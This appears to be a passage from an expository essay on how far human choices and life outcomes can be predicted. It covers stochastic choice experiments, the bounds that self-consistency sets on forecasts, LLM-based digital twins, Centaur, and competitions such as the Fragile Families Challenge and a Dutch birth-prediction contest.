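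Agranov and Ortoleva suspected that some people vary their answers deliberately. For *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2015), they asked 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to choose between gambles. The roll of a fair four-sided die decided how many tokens each gamble paid, and each token was worth five cents. One "hard" question was a choice between a gamble paying 13, 30, 51 or 81 tokens and one paying 19, 32, 38 or 86, which have the same average.

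Agranov and Ortoleva asked students the same questions repeatedly. When the repeats were far apart and came without warning, 90 percent of the students changed their answer to at least one question. When the researchers then asked each question three times in a row, and told the students in advance, 71 percent still gave different answers to at least one question. Of those who had varied their answers, 79 percent said they had done it deliberately, usually to hedge or diversify.

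Hedging can make sense for a cautious person who isn't sure how to value the gambles, even though the experimenters paid for only one randomly selected round. Someone who picks gamble A once and gamble B twice has in effect chosen a lottery. If the experimenters select that question, the person has a one-third chance of getting A and a two-thirds chance of getting B. Suppose Nadia has two ways of valuing the gambles. By one, A is worth the same as $10 for sure and B the same as $4 for sure, and by the other these values are swapped. If she judges each option by its lower value, A and B are both worth $4. A coin toss between them is worth more than $4 by either method, so she prefers the toss.

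Agranov and Ortoleva also sometimes let the students pay one token to have a computer toss a coin for them, and 29 percent did so at least once.

Almost all the variation was in the hard questions. Agranov and Ortoleva argue that similar utilities can't fully explain it, so unintended noise is not the main cause. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reply that the experiment couldn't separate the two explanations, because the average payoffs differed by at most 7.25 tokens in the hard questions and by at least 15 in the easy ones. Their own 37 pairs filled this gap, and students were less consistent the closer they were to indifference.

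They also tested directly whether people varied their answers on purpose. For each pair of gambles, the students could choose an urn containing four balls, each standing for one of the gambles, in any combination. A student who had wanted to pick A three times out of four could choose an urn with three A balls. The urns they chose did not match the proportions of their earlier answers.

In another experiment, 221 people recruited online chose a free coin toss 12 percent of the time and a costly one only 4.5 percent of the time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people randomise on purpose when an experiment makes the option obvious, and a few of their participants said they had been hedging. But their results suggest that deliberate randomising explains little of the inconsistency when repeated choices are far apart and unannounced.

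Closeness in utility doesn't fully explain why people waver, though. None of Agranov and Ortoleva's students wavered between a certain 98 tokens and a certain 103, close as those amounts are, but between 39 and 51 percent wavered on each hard question. A model that adds the same random noise to every comparison can't easily account for this. A better model might assume that people's attitude to risk varies from moment to moment, since no such attitude would make 98 tokens better than 103.

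### Choosing and pricing

Answers can also change because the question takes a different form. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, studied pairs of bets such as these:

- a 97 percent chance of winning $4, and otherwise a loss of $1
- a 31 percent chance of winning $16, and otherwise a loss of $1.50.

The bets pay $3.85 and about $3.93 on average. People tended to choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards for the bet's other features, usually too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the size of the prize matters less.

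Reversals of this kind also make a money pump possible. Suppose Nadia will buy or sell the long shot for $6 and the safe bet for $3, but prefers the safe bet when choosing between them. A trader could sell her the long shot for $6, swap it for the safe bet, and then buy the safe bet back for $3. She would be $3 poorer and have no bet.

Random errors would also produce some reversals, but in both directions. The observed reversals are mostly in one direction, so averaging many answers doesn't remove them. Nadia could be perfectly consistent in her choices and in the prices she sets, and the two could still disagree.

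When methods of measuring preferences give different results, an experimenter has to repeat each method to find out how much of the difference comes from the method. Suchy and Toussaert (2024) designed a study that does this in *How Robust is Commitment Demand?* Participants rank, price and choose between seven versions of a meal-ordering site, some of which hide tempting dishes, and then repeat all three tasks. The researchers were concerned that people's apparent wish to restrict their own options may partly be measurement error. They cite an experiment in which about half the people who took up a contract to go to the gym more often also took up a contract to go less often.

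Some researchers conclude from reversals that people construct their preferences when asked, rather than reporting ones they already have. On this view, Nadia doesn't have a price for the long shot until she has to name one, and the way she works it out affects the price she gives. Others think that people have stable preferences, which their answers reflect more accurately as they gain experience.

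Spicer and colleagues' results support parts of both views. Practice made people more consistent, as the second view predicts, but they may have settled on a simple rule for answering quickly instead of discovering what they had wanted all along. People don't need to construct a preference when one option is just more of the same thing, such as 103 tokens instead of 98. The case for construction is strongest when they have to trade one feature against another, such as a larger prize against a better chance of winning.

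A forecaster can work with either view, as long as the model includes the form of the question. The difference matters more for identifying what Nadia really prefers, because if her choices and her prices give opposite rankings, we need some further reason to treat either ranking as her real preference.

### Why self-consistency is not a ceiling

It may seem that nobody could predict Nadia more accurately than she agrees with herself. This is wrong. Suppose that whenever someone offers her curry or pizza, she picks curry with probability 0.85, independently of her earlier choices. Two of her answers agree if both are curry or both are pizza, so the probability of agreement is

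0.85² + 0.15² = 0.7225 + 0.0225 = 0.745.

But a forecaster who always guesses curry will be right 85 percent of the time. Her last answer is a worse predictor than her usual answer, because it may have been an unusual one.

More generally, if she picks her favourite with probability p, which is at least one half, her self-consistency is p² + (1 − p)². The best possible accuracy is p, which exceeds her self-consistency by (2p − 1)(1 − p). This difference is zero only if she chooses entirely at random or never varies. If we know her self-consistency a, we can work backwards to the best accuracy:

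p = (1 + √(2a − 1))/2.

With a at 0.745, the square root is 0.7 and p is 0.85.

This formula assumes that p is the same for every question. If p varies, the formula gives an upper limit on the best accuracy. Suppose Nadia always gives the same answer to 49 percent of questions and picks at random on the rest. Her average self-consistency is again 74.5 percent, because she agrees with herself on all of the first group and, on average, half of the rest. The best accuracy is also 74.5 percent, since nobody can expect to predict more than half of her random answers. For any mixture of questions, the best average accuracy lies between the average self-consistency and the figure from the formula. Self-consistency was 80.7 percent for Spicer and colleagues' first set of gambles, so the best accuracy for that set would be somewhere between 80.7 and 89.2 percent.

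Researchers who ask language models to answer as particular people often report normalised accuracy, which is a model's accuracy divided by the person's self-consistency. In the curry example, the best forecaster would score 0.85/0.745, or 114 percent.

### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that Nadia's answers are independent, that her probabilities stay the same, and that the forecaster knows her favourite but not how one occasion differs from another.

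Nadia's answers may not be independent if she remembers earlier ones. If she picks curry or pizza at random the first time and then always repeats that answer, her self-consistency is 100 percent, although nobody could have predicted her first answer more than half the time. If she deliberately alternates between the two, successive answers never agree, but a forecaster who has noticed the pattern is always right.

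Wilcox (2024), in *Conditional Independence in a Binary Choice Experiment*, tested whether one choice influences the next. He gave 204 people the same 12 questions twice, 50 trials apart. The question just before each one made a risky choice attractive in one round and a safe choice attractive in the other. People's answers did not depend significantly on what they had just chosen. But his test assumes that they did not remember their first-round answers, so it can't show whether memory makes people look more consistent than they are.

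People can look less predictable than they are when their probability of choosing each option changes over time. If Nadia always wants soup in winter and salad in summer, her answers in January and July never agree, but both can be predicted from the date. Agreement falls as the gap between repeats grows, which suggests that something like this happens on a smaller scale, even within an hour.

Extra information can also raise the limit, just as it lowers the best possible error in the completeness ratio. Suppose Nadia takes curry whenever she has slept well, which is on 85 percent of days, and pizza otherwise. Her answers on any two days agree 74.5 percent of the time. A forecaster who knows only how often she picks each dish can be right at most 85 percent of the time, while one who also knows how she slept can be right every time.

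Even if someone answers consistently, her answers may not reflect her preferences. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2025), in *Who Likes It More?*, point out that people who give the socially acceptable answer in a survey will probably give it again. They cite 20 years of Swiss surveys taken after national votes, in which reported support for measures that seemed liberal or public-spirited was higher than in the actual results.

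### Slot machines and the number of choices left

People's choices might look random only because the model is too simple. *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the Horizon Task, in which people choose between two slot machines. Each machine pays between 1 and 100 points, and one pays more on average. In every game, the experimenter dictates the first four choices, either two on each machine or three on one and one on the other. The player then makes either one free choice or six.

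With only one free choice, it makes sense to pick the machine that seems better, but with six, a player may gain by trying the other machine first, because what she learns can improve her later choices. Psychologists distinguish directed exploration, in which people favour the machine they know less about, from random exploration, in which their choices become more variable.

The standard model uses the logit rule. A player picks machine A over machine B with probability

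P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−(R + αI + b)/η)).

R is A's average points so far minus B's. I is 1 if A is the less familiar machine, −1 if B is, and 0 if the player has seen both equally often, so α measures directed exploration. b measures a preference for the left or right side. The noise, η, is the inverse of β, so a higher η means choices follow the points less closely.

Luo and colleagues combined data from earlier studies of 1,392 people aged 10 to 74, who made 1,270,695 choices, including the dictated ones. As expected, the fitted noise was higher when players had six free choices. This was true even when they had seen both machines equally often, so neither offered more to learn.

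But the standard model is very simple, and players might have been following a pattern it can't represent. Luo and colleagues therefore trained several kinds of neural network to predict the first free choice in each game, and tested them on games the networks had not seen.

| Model | Accuracy with one free choice | Accuracy with six free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, same for everyone | 80.7% | 73.2% |
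| Networks without players' identities | 81.1% | 73.1% |
| Networks with players' identities | 81.9% | 75.9% |
| Networks using only each player's first game | 82.8% | 75.3% |
| Networks that carried over information from earlier games | 78.4% | 73.0% |

Without the player's identity as an input, the networks did hardly any better than the standard model. Adding it helped more in the games with six free choices, and reduced the gap in accuracy from eight points to six. Some of what had looked like noise was therefore stable differences between people.

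The rest of the gap was already there in people's first game, so it didn't arise only from learning over many games. Information from earlier games didn't eliminate it, and the networks gave that information little weight. Within the longer games, players generally became more predictable as they used up their free choices, as one would expect if people vary their choices more when they have more to gain from exploring. But even their last choice was less predictable than the single free choice in the short games.

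The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its conclusion. Luo and colleagues caution that they didn't measure where players were looking, whether they fidgeted, or how alert or bored they were. If any of these affected choices, the networks couldn't distinguish their effect from chance, even if it followed strict rules. They conclude that the remaining variation is consistent with real randomness, and that a lack of flexibility in the models can't fully explain it.

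### Chance, hidden causes and poor models

A forecast can therefore be wrong for at least three reasons: the model uses its information badly, something unmeasured affected the choice, or there is real randomness in the brain. Different experiments help to tell these apart.

Researchers can test whether a model is missing a pattern by giving a more flexible model the same information, as Luo and colleagues did. If the flexible model predicts new data better, the original was missing a pattern, but if it doesn't, both could still be missing a pattern too subtle to learn from the available data. Repeating identical questions avoids this problem, because a rule that uses only the question must give the same forecast every time. An earlier version of the Horizon Task repeated identical games for this reason. Some of the variation in people's choices was the same each time a game was repeated,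 so a better model could have predicted it, but a substantial part changed between repeats.

Asking someone the same question twice can't show whether a changed answer came from chance or from a hidden cause, such as a change in mood. To tell these apart, researchers have to control possible causes or measure them. Spicer and colleagues controlled the order of the questions and found that it explained none of the inconsistency. Luo and colleagues suggest recording eye movements, fidgeting, pupil size and heart rate. If adding these measurements to a model improves its predictions of people's choices, some of the apparent chance had a cause, but if it doesn't, an unmeasured cause could still be responsible.

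No record of choices can therefore prove that chance in the brain is responsible. Evidence from inside the brain helps. Luo and colleagues cite research in which monkeys' neural activity became more variable during random exploration, while the signals related to their choices became weaker. But that activity could have earlier causes. A forecaster who can't measure those causes will make the same errors whether or not they exist.

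## Models of whole persons

In the experiments described so far, forecasters knew a few numbers about a gamble or a game and, at most, how a person had chosen in similar problems. Some researchers try to model the whole person instead. They give a language model detailed information about someone, such as an interview or hundreds of survey answers, and ask it to answer new questions as that person would. A model used this way is called a digital twin.

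A twin of Nadia may be accurate because its answers reflect what the prompt says about her, or because she answers as most people do.

### From an interview to a prediction

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built twins of 1,052 American adults in four steps:

1. An AI interviewer talked with each participant for about two hours. It began by asking for the story of their life and went on to family, work, health, politics and money, making up follow-up questions as it went. The average participant spoke about 6,500 words.
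2. Participants completed the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire about attitudes and circumstances. They also took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments.
3. The researchers put each transcript into a language model's prompt, followed by up to four survey questions, and asked for that participant's answers. They did not retrain the model.
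4. Two weeks later, participants repeated everything except the interview.

Some twins used survey answers instead of the interview, and others used both. Their prompts never included the participant's answers that were to be predicted. Park and colleagues also dropped 27 survey questions that nearly repeated an interview question, which left 150.

On those 150 questions, participants gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5 percent of the time. Twins built from interviews and surveys with GPT-4o matched the original answers 68.3 percent of the time. Dividing 68.3 by 79.5 gives a normalised accuracy of 0.86. In November 2026, Park and colleagues added results for Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model:

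| Information in the prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 56.2% (0.71) | 60.4% (0.77) |
| Survey answers | 64.9% (0.82) | 69.3% (0.88) |
| Interview | 65.6% (0.83) | 69.4% (0.88) |
| Interview and survey answers | 68.3% (0.86) | 72.8% (0.92) |

The figures in brackets are normalised accuracies. Other accounts give slightly different numbers for GPT-4o. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* gives 0.85 for the interview twins, and *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) quotes 0.74 for demographics alone.

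These ratios make the twins look more tailored to individuals than they are. Always guessing the most common answer to each question, with no information about the participant, would be right 59.3 percent of the time. That is a normalised accuracy of 0.75, which is better than GPT-4o's score with demographics. Self-consistency is also not an upper limit on accuracy, so a score of 0.92 doesn't mean that only 8 percent is left to gain.

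### What the interview adds

Still, Claude Opus 5.5 was nine percentage points more accurate with the interview than with demographics. Park and colleagues found that the interviews directly stated the answer to about one survey question in ten, and gave some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, someone who says they are a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

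What people told the interviewer mattered much more than how they said it. When the researchers replaced each transcript with a bullet-point summary, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 68.7 percent. When they randomly deleted 80 percent of each transcript, accuracy was 67.1 percent. Interviews were more useful for predicting facts about people's lives, and survey answers were more useful for predicting attitudes, so combining the two worked best.

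A conventional statistical model did about as well as the best of these twins. Park and colleagues trained gradient-boosted trees, the method that won the CPC18 competition, to predict each answer from a person's demographics and other survey answers. The trees were right 72.6 percent of the time, but unlike the twins, they had been trained on about 840 other people's answers to the same question. With examples from only 200 people, they were right 69.8 percent of the time, about the same as a twin built from an interview.

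The researchers then fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers. It reached 75.2 percent when the prompt included the person's interview and survey answers, but 62.2 percent when it included only demographics. Both versions could learn how people in general answer these questions, so the 13-point gap is good evidence that the twins use information about the individual.

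### Playing for money

The results for the five economic games are much worse. In these games, participants decided, for example, how much money to give to a stranger or contribute to a shared pot. The GPT-4o twins built from interviews had a normalised score of 0.66. This score is based on correlations rather than the share of correct answers. It is the correlation between a person's five choices and their twin's, divided by the correlation between the person's choices and those they made two weeks later.

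With Claude Opus 5.5, the score for interview twins fell to 0.48, below the 0.61 for twins given only demographic data. Even a high score would not show that a twin captures much about the individual, because if nearly everyone is more generous in one game than in another, a twin that follows this pattern will correlate well with almost anybody.

A better test is whether the twins of generous people are more generous than other twins in the same game. Park and colleagues found that people's choices and their twins' choices had an average correlation of 0.11 for the interview twins and 0.04 for the demographic ones. People's own choices two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.44. So the interviews contained a little information about who was generous, but not enough to make the predictions more accurate than predicting the average choice for everyone. Both methods were off by an average of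 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1.

One reason is that the twins stayed close to the model's default. When given no information about a participant, Claude Opus 5.5 contributed half its money to the shared pot. The interview twins contributed 54 percent on average, and the real participants 74 percent. Park and colleagues suggest that people's descriptions of themselves may not show how they behave when money or reputation is at stake, and that adding records of their behaviour might help.

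### The typical person

Olivier Toubia and colleagues built a larger public dataset, Twin-2K-500, by asking 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions over four waves, including tests of personality, reasoning and economic preferences. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original LLM digital twins based on this dataset were 71.7 percent accurate, which is 87.7 percent of people's consistency with their own earlier answers.

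These percentages aren't comparable with those for the General Social Survey, because this measure gives credit for near misses. If Nadia answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin is off by one sixth of the scale and scores 0.833. A twin can do well on this measure without any information about her. If five people answer 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6, a model that always answers 5 has an average accuracy of 0.93, but it doesn't distinguish any of them from the others.

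*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of the twins' accuracy was specific to the individual. In 19 new studies, on topics from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, it compared the answers of 1,784 people from the Twin-2K-500 sample with those of their twins on 164 outcomes.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
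| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The correlation measures whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that do the same. Hundreds of extra answers raised it from 0.145 to 0.197 but did not significantly change accuracy.

Peng and colleagues describe five distortions in the twins' answers:

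- Too little individuality: the answers stay close to what the model would give for anyone, and vary too little from person to person.
- Stereotyping: they are closer to what the model predicts from demographics than to what the person answered.
- Uneven representation: twins are more accurate for some social groups than for others.
- Ideological bias: the answers lean in particular directions, such as towards a favourable view of technology.
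- Too much rationality: the twins are better informed and more logical than the people they represent.

Park and colleagues checked their own twins for the same problems. The demographic twins were generic, agreeing with a model that had no information about the person 75 percent of the time and with the actual person only 61 percent of the time. Twins built from interviews and surveys agreed with that model 64 percent of the time and with the person 73 percent of the time. They also agreed more often with the person than with the demographic twin, though only by 3.6 percentage points. But in the economic games, they matched people's departures from self-interest no more closely than the demographic twins did.

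The two studies' results differ partly because they used different models and information about people. The questions probably matter too. The General Social Survey asks many related questions, so Nadia's view on one kind of government spending is easier to guess from a prompt that includes her views on others. Peng and colleagues used new studies, many of which had little to do with the earlier questions.

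### Which information helps

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested six other models on 17 tasks from Twin-2K-500: three versions of DeepSeek, gpt-oss-120b, Gemma-4-31B-it and Qwen 2.5 Max. Accuracy ranged from 67.8 to 72.0 percent, so none was much better than the original twins. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no higher than random answers might produce.

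The twins were also too rational, as Peng and colleagues had found. In a classic experiment, an arbitrary number influences people's guesses about how many countries are in Africa. The Qwen twins gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95 percent of cases, whatever number came first. In a scenario about a risky vaccine, about 45 percent of people typically refuse it, but in the models for which Zhang and Ma give a figure, at most 9.4 percent of the twins did. Five of the models each reproduced between 5 and 7 of the 16 psychological effects that the human participants showed, and DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11.

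The relevance of the information mattered more than the amount. In another part of the study, twins completed a questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). A prompt with only the answers most relevant to these traits worked nearly as well as one with everything known about the person, and both worked better than one with demographics alone.

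Ordinary writing seems less useful. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models a person's Facebook posts and had them fill in a 60-question Big Five test as that person. They used GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, mostly older models. The posts did not consistently improve the models' predictions, and adding more didn't reliably reduce the error. The models did best for people with average personalities and often gave middling scores to people with extreme ones.

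Di Cursi and colleagues also gave the models a person's true trait scores instead of the posts. GPT-4 then answered the questionnaire fairly consistently with those scores, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. So part of the difficulty is inferring someone's personality from their writing, even when a model can act out a personality described to it.

The most encouraging result comes from survey data that was not collected for building digital twins. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has run for 41 years. They tested each of 60 combinations of model, prompt and amount of information on 183 held-out questions. The best accuracy was 78.8 percent, with Gemma 4, and the best correlation across people was 0.590, with Qwen 3. Both came from prompts that listed all the person's available answers as a dialogue. Prompts that used a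 written summary of the person were less accurate.

A correlation of 0.590 is three times what Peng and colleagues found. A likely reason is that the held-out questions came from the same survey as the prompts, which covers work, family and household circumstances. If Nadia's prompt includes her job and working hours, her income is easier to guess. A correct guess would reflect real knowledge of Nadia, but it wouldn't show that a twin could predict what she would do in an unfamiliar situation.

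### Replacing respondents

Researchers and companies hope that digital twins can replace some of the people they survey. Getting the average right isn't enough for this purpose. If we shuffled a perfect set of twin answers among the participants, the average and the spread would stay the same, but a twin's answer would no longer help predict the answer of the person it models.

Statistical methods can combine a sample of human answers with twin answers and correct for the twins' errors. How much this helps depends on the correlation r between people's answers and their twins'. When estimating an average, even an unlimited supply of twins from the same population can make n human answers worth at most

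n/(1 − r²).

1,000 human answers are worth at most about 1,042 if r is 0.2, as in Peng and colleagues' studies, and at most about 1,530 if r is 0.59.

Wang and colleagues tested such methods on 12 behavioural studies from Twin-2K-500. They added a study of how Democrats and Republicans think the other side sees them, because a person's party should make those answers easier to predict. The digital twins could reproduce average human effects but gave little information about which people differed from the average. Newer models and richer descriptions improved some results but did not reliably reduce the number of human answers needed.

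In Park and colleagues' five experiments, twins built from interviews and surveys typically exaggerated even the average effects about fivefold. A researcher who planned a study using such results would recruit far too few people to detect the real effect.

### Centaur

Marcel Binz and colleagues built Centaur, published in 2025, by training a language model on the choices of many people instead of giving it a long description of one person. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a dataset of more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments.

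Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that Binz and colleagues rewrote each experiment as text by hand, with each participant's whole session in a single document. They then trained Centaur to predict each choice from the text before it. When Centaur predicts a participant's fiftieth choice in an experiment, it can therefore use that person's first 49 choices as well as what it has learned from other people.

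Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants left out of its training data. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) reports that Centaur predicted these participants' choices better than the specialised models psychologists had developed for each task. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that its predictions also carried over to new tasks and domains.

A follow-up study by Binz and colleagues, using a larger dataset called Psych-201, found that post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant, makes models' behaviour less like people's. This may help explain why digital twins are too rational, since researchers usually build them from assistants. Telling an ordinary chat model to play a particular person also did not improve predictions of that person's choices.

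Orr and colleagues accept that Centaur predicts well but deny that it is a step towards a theory of the mind. A theory should explain how mental processes produce behaviour, and it should rule some behaviour out. For example, no serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones. Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur could learn to predict people with such memories just as easily as real people, so its success doesn't explain why memory works as it does. This is similar to the complaint that a flexible theory of choice can fit almost anything.

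Binz and colleagues gave Centaur text versions of the experiments but never gave those versions to human participants. Many of the original experiments used pictures or timed responses, so Centaur and the people it predicts were not doing quite the same task.

Da Pelo and colleagues add that models can match people's behaviour without working in the same way. They tested other language models on a learning task that had been important in the case for Centaur. These models had no special training on the task, only a description of its structure, but some fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did.

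Binz and colleagues originally presented Centaur as the first unified model of human cognition, but made a more cautious claim in the published version. They argue that a model that can predict behaviour in any domain is a key step towards a unified theory. A defender could add that accurate predictions are useful to theorists even without an explanation. Zhu and colleagues, for example, used a neural network with no built-in theory to show how much economic models were missing in their games. Centaur could do the same for theories of memory or learning.

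The criticism matters less for forecasting Nadia's choices than for identifying what she values.

### How much is about the person?

We can use the General Social Survey results to estimate how much of a twin's accuracy depends on information about the individual. Random guessing would be right 35.2 percent of the time, and always giving the most common answer would be right 59.3 percent of the time. The best twin that Park and colleagues built without fine-tuning was right 72.8 percent of the time. Of its 37.6-point advantage over guessing, 24.1 points require only knowing the most common answers. The other 13.5 points, about a third of the advantage, come from information about the individual. Demographics alone account for only about one of those 13.5 points.

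In Peng and colleagues' studies, personal information accounted for a much smaller share of the improvement over random answers. Twins scored 0.119 above random answers, while the same model with no information about the person scored 0.105 above them. The difference of 0.014 is about 12 percent of the improvement, and demographics alone produced most of it. In the economic games, personal information did not improve accuracy at all.

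The accuracy a digital twin gains from personal information is more impressive when we compare it with the gain from asking the person again. Suppose we wanted to guess how Nadia answered the General Social Survey two weeks ago. Asking her again would be about 20 percentage points more accurate than guessing the most common answers. Her digital twin would provide about two thirds of that improvement without anyone asking her those questions.

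## Predicting lives over years

The digital twins had to reproduce answers that people gave within weeks of an interview. Predicting what will happen to someone years later is harder, partly because some of the events that matter may not have happened yet.

### From age nine to age fifteen

Since about 2000, researchers have followed thousands of children born in large American cities, many of them to unmarried parents. They interviewed the parents, the teachers and eventually the children, and tested and measured the children at home. In 2017, outside researchers could get the records up to age nine but not those from age fifteen. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues used this gap to run a competition, the Fragile Families Challenge, which they describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020).

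The 160 teams received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age nine. For half of the families they also saw six outcomes at age fifteen: the child's school grades, perseverance or "grit", eviction, material hardship, whether the child's main caregiver had been laid off, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training. The teams had to predict these outcomes for the other families.

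The score was

R² = 1 − (squared error of the model)/(squared error of always guessing the average).

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model that does no better than guessing the average for everyone has an R² of 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 makes the typical error only about 11 percent smaller than guessing the average would.

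Salganik and colleagues compared the entries with a simple regression that used only four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age nine. This regression was only slightly worse than the best entry and better than many of the others. The teams' predictions were also closer to each other than to the truth. All the teams did badly on the same unusual cases, such as children with very low grades and families who had lost their homes.

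The six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models … Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) therefore predicted 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 percent of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. A regression with a single variable did almost as well as the chosen model, with a median difference in R² of 0.01.

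Some outcomes were much more predictable. R² was 0.63 for whether the child's parents were married to each other, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. The best machine-learning model predicted height far better than a regression that used only the child's sex, but adding the child's height percentile at age nine made the regression as accurate as the model. In general, outcomes about parents were more predictable than outcomes about teenagers, perhaps because adults' lives are more settled.

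### What the survey missed

For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had failed. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far from what the best model had predicted. To avoid steering the conversation, they did not tell the main interviewer the child's grades or the prediction.

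They divide the expected squared error of any model into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²].

Here Y is a child's grade average, X is everything the survey recorded about the child, and f(X) is the prediction. The first part, irreducible error, is the variation in grades among children with identical records. It corresponds to the best possible error in the completeness ratio. The second part, learning error, arises when a model's prediction differs from the average grade of those children.

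Some irreducible error came from events after age nine. Bella (a pseudonym) had a happy, stable childhood, but then her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. Charles usually did well at his online school, but during the term the survey covered, he was working in the basement, where he often played video games. The model had predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4, but his was 1.75. His grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs.

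In other cases the survey had missed something or measured it crudely. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning and her grandparents helped her get into a better school. She did much better than the model predicted. Hennessey had said at age nine that she was "not very close" to her mother, which was the lowest answer available. That answer didn't distinguish a distant relationship from one like hers, which included physical fights and calls to the police.

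These are explanations after the fact, and we can't test what would have happened if Bella's father had lived. But they suggest why another few hundred survey questions might not have helped much. Lundberg and colleagues did not find any small set of missing variables that would have greatly improved the predictions. Adding many variables also makes learning harder. Even a model with 1,000 variables has 500,500 numbers to estimate if any two variables can interact, and the teams had about 2,000 families to learn from.

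*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) objects that nobody can call an outcome unpredictable without saying what information the forecaster has. Lundberg and colleagues' definition already allows for this, because their irreducible error shrinks when the survey records more. But the word "irreducible" is still misleading if it suggests that Charles's basement was pure chance.

### Six million people

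A few thousand families may be too few. The Netherlands keeps linked records of every resident's household, income, education, work and housing. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes another competition, in which 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used the linked records for about six million people. Others used a survey that also asked about health, values, relationships and whether people intended to have children, but it had known outcomes for only 1,382 people.

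Accuracy is a poor measure here. Only 15 percent of the people in the records had a child, so a forecaster who always predicted "no child" would be right 85 percent of the time without identifying a single parent. The competition instead used the F1 score, which combines the share of parents that a model finds with the share of its predicted parents who had a child. The score is 1 only if both shares are 100 percent.

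| Model | Share of parents found | Share of predicted parents who had a child | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best with official records | 64% | 55% | 0.59 |
| Best with survey | 66% | 91% | 0.76 |

The survey scored higher partly because more of its respondents had children. After adjusting for this, Sivak and colleagues still got 0.63 from the survey, so the millions of extra cases in the official records had not made up for the missing questions. With the records, accuracy hardly improved after the first 100,000 people. Newer methods did not help either. A transformer trained on sequences of life events and a language model trained on written versions of people's records both scored 0.57, slightly below the winning decision trees.

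The survey's most useful question was whether people intended to have a child, and when. A model using only their answers to this question scored 0.64, and most of the competitors' survey models did not beat it.

### Wanting a child and having one

A forecaster can know exactly what someone wants and still be wrong about what happens to them. Sivak and colleagues estimated how often this would occur with births. They simulated people with clear, unchanging intentions about having children, which their partners shared. The forecaster knew these intentions, each person's age and whether they had a partner. Everyone who wanted a child and had a partner started trying at once. The only uncertainty came from how long conception took, whether the pregnancy survived, and whether contraception failed.

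Even then, the best possible F1 for the survey was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births were assumed to result from failed contraception. So biology alone would prevent perfect prediction, but it can't explain the whole gap between 0.76 and 1. Real couples also disagree, separate, postpone trying and change their minds, and only some of these are changes in what a person wants.

The outcomes in the Fragile Families Challenge are even less like choices. An employer decides on a layoff, and a landlord and a court decide on an eviction. Nobody wants either, so a perfect model of a mother's preferences might be almost no help in predicting whether she will be laid off or evicted. The low scores are therefore only weak evidence that preferences are hard to predict, although they are good evidence that life outcomes are.

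It is also a mistake to treat a correct forecast as a measure of preference alone. If Nadia says she intends to have a child and then has one, a forecast based on her answer was right, but her answer may have reflected her partner's wishes and her finances as well as her own preference.

### How predictable is tomorrow afternoon?

Everyday movement seems far more predictable. In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2010) studied three months of phone records from 45,000 people, which showed the mobile tower each person was near whenever they used their phone. Each tower covered about three square kilometres. The researchers concluded that an ideal algorithm could predict a typical person's tower for the next hour up to 93 percent of the time.

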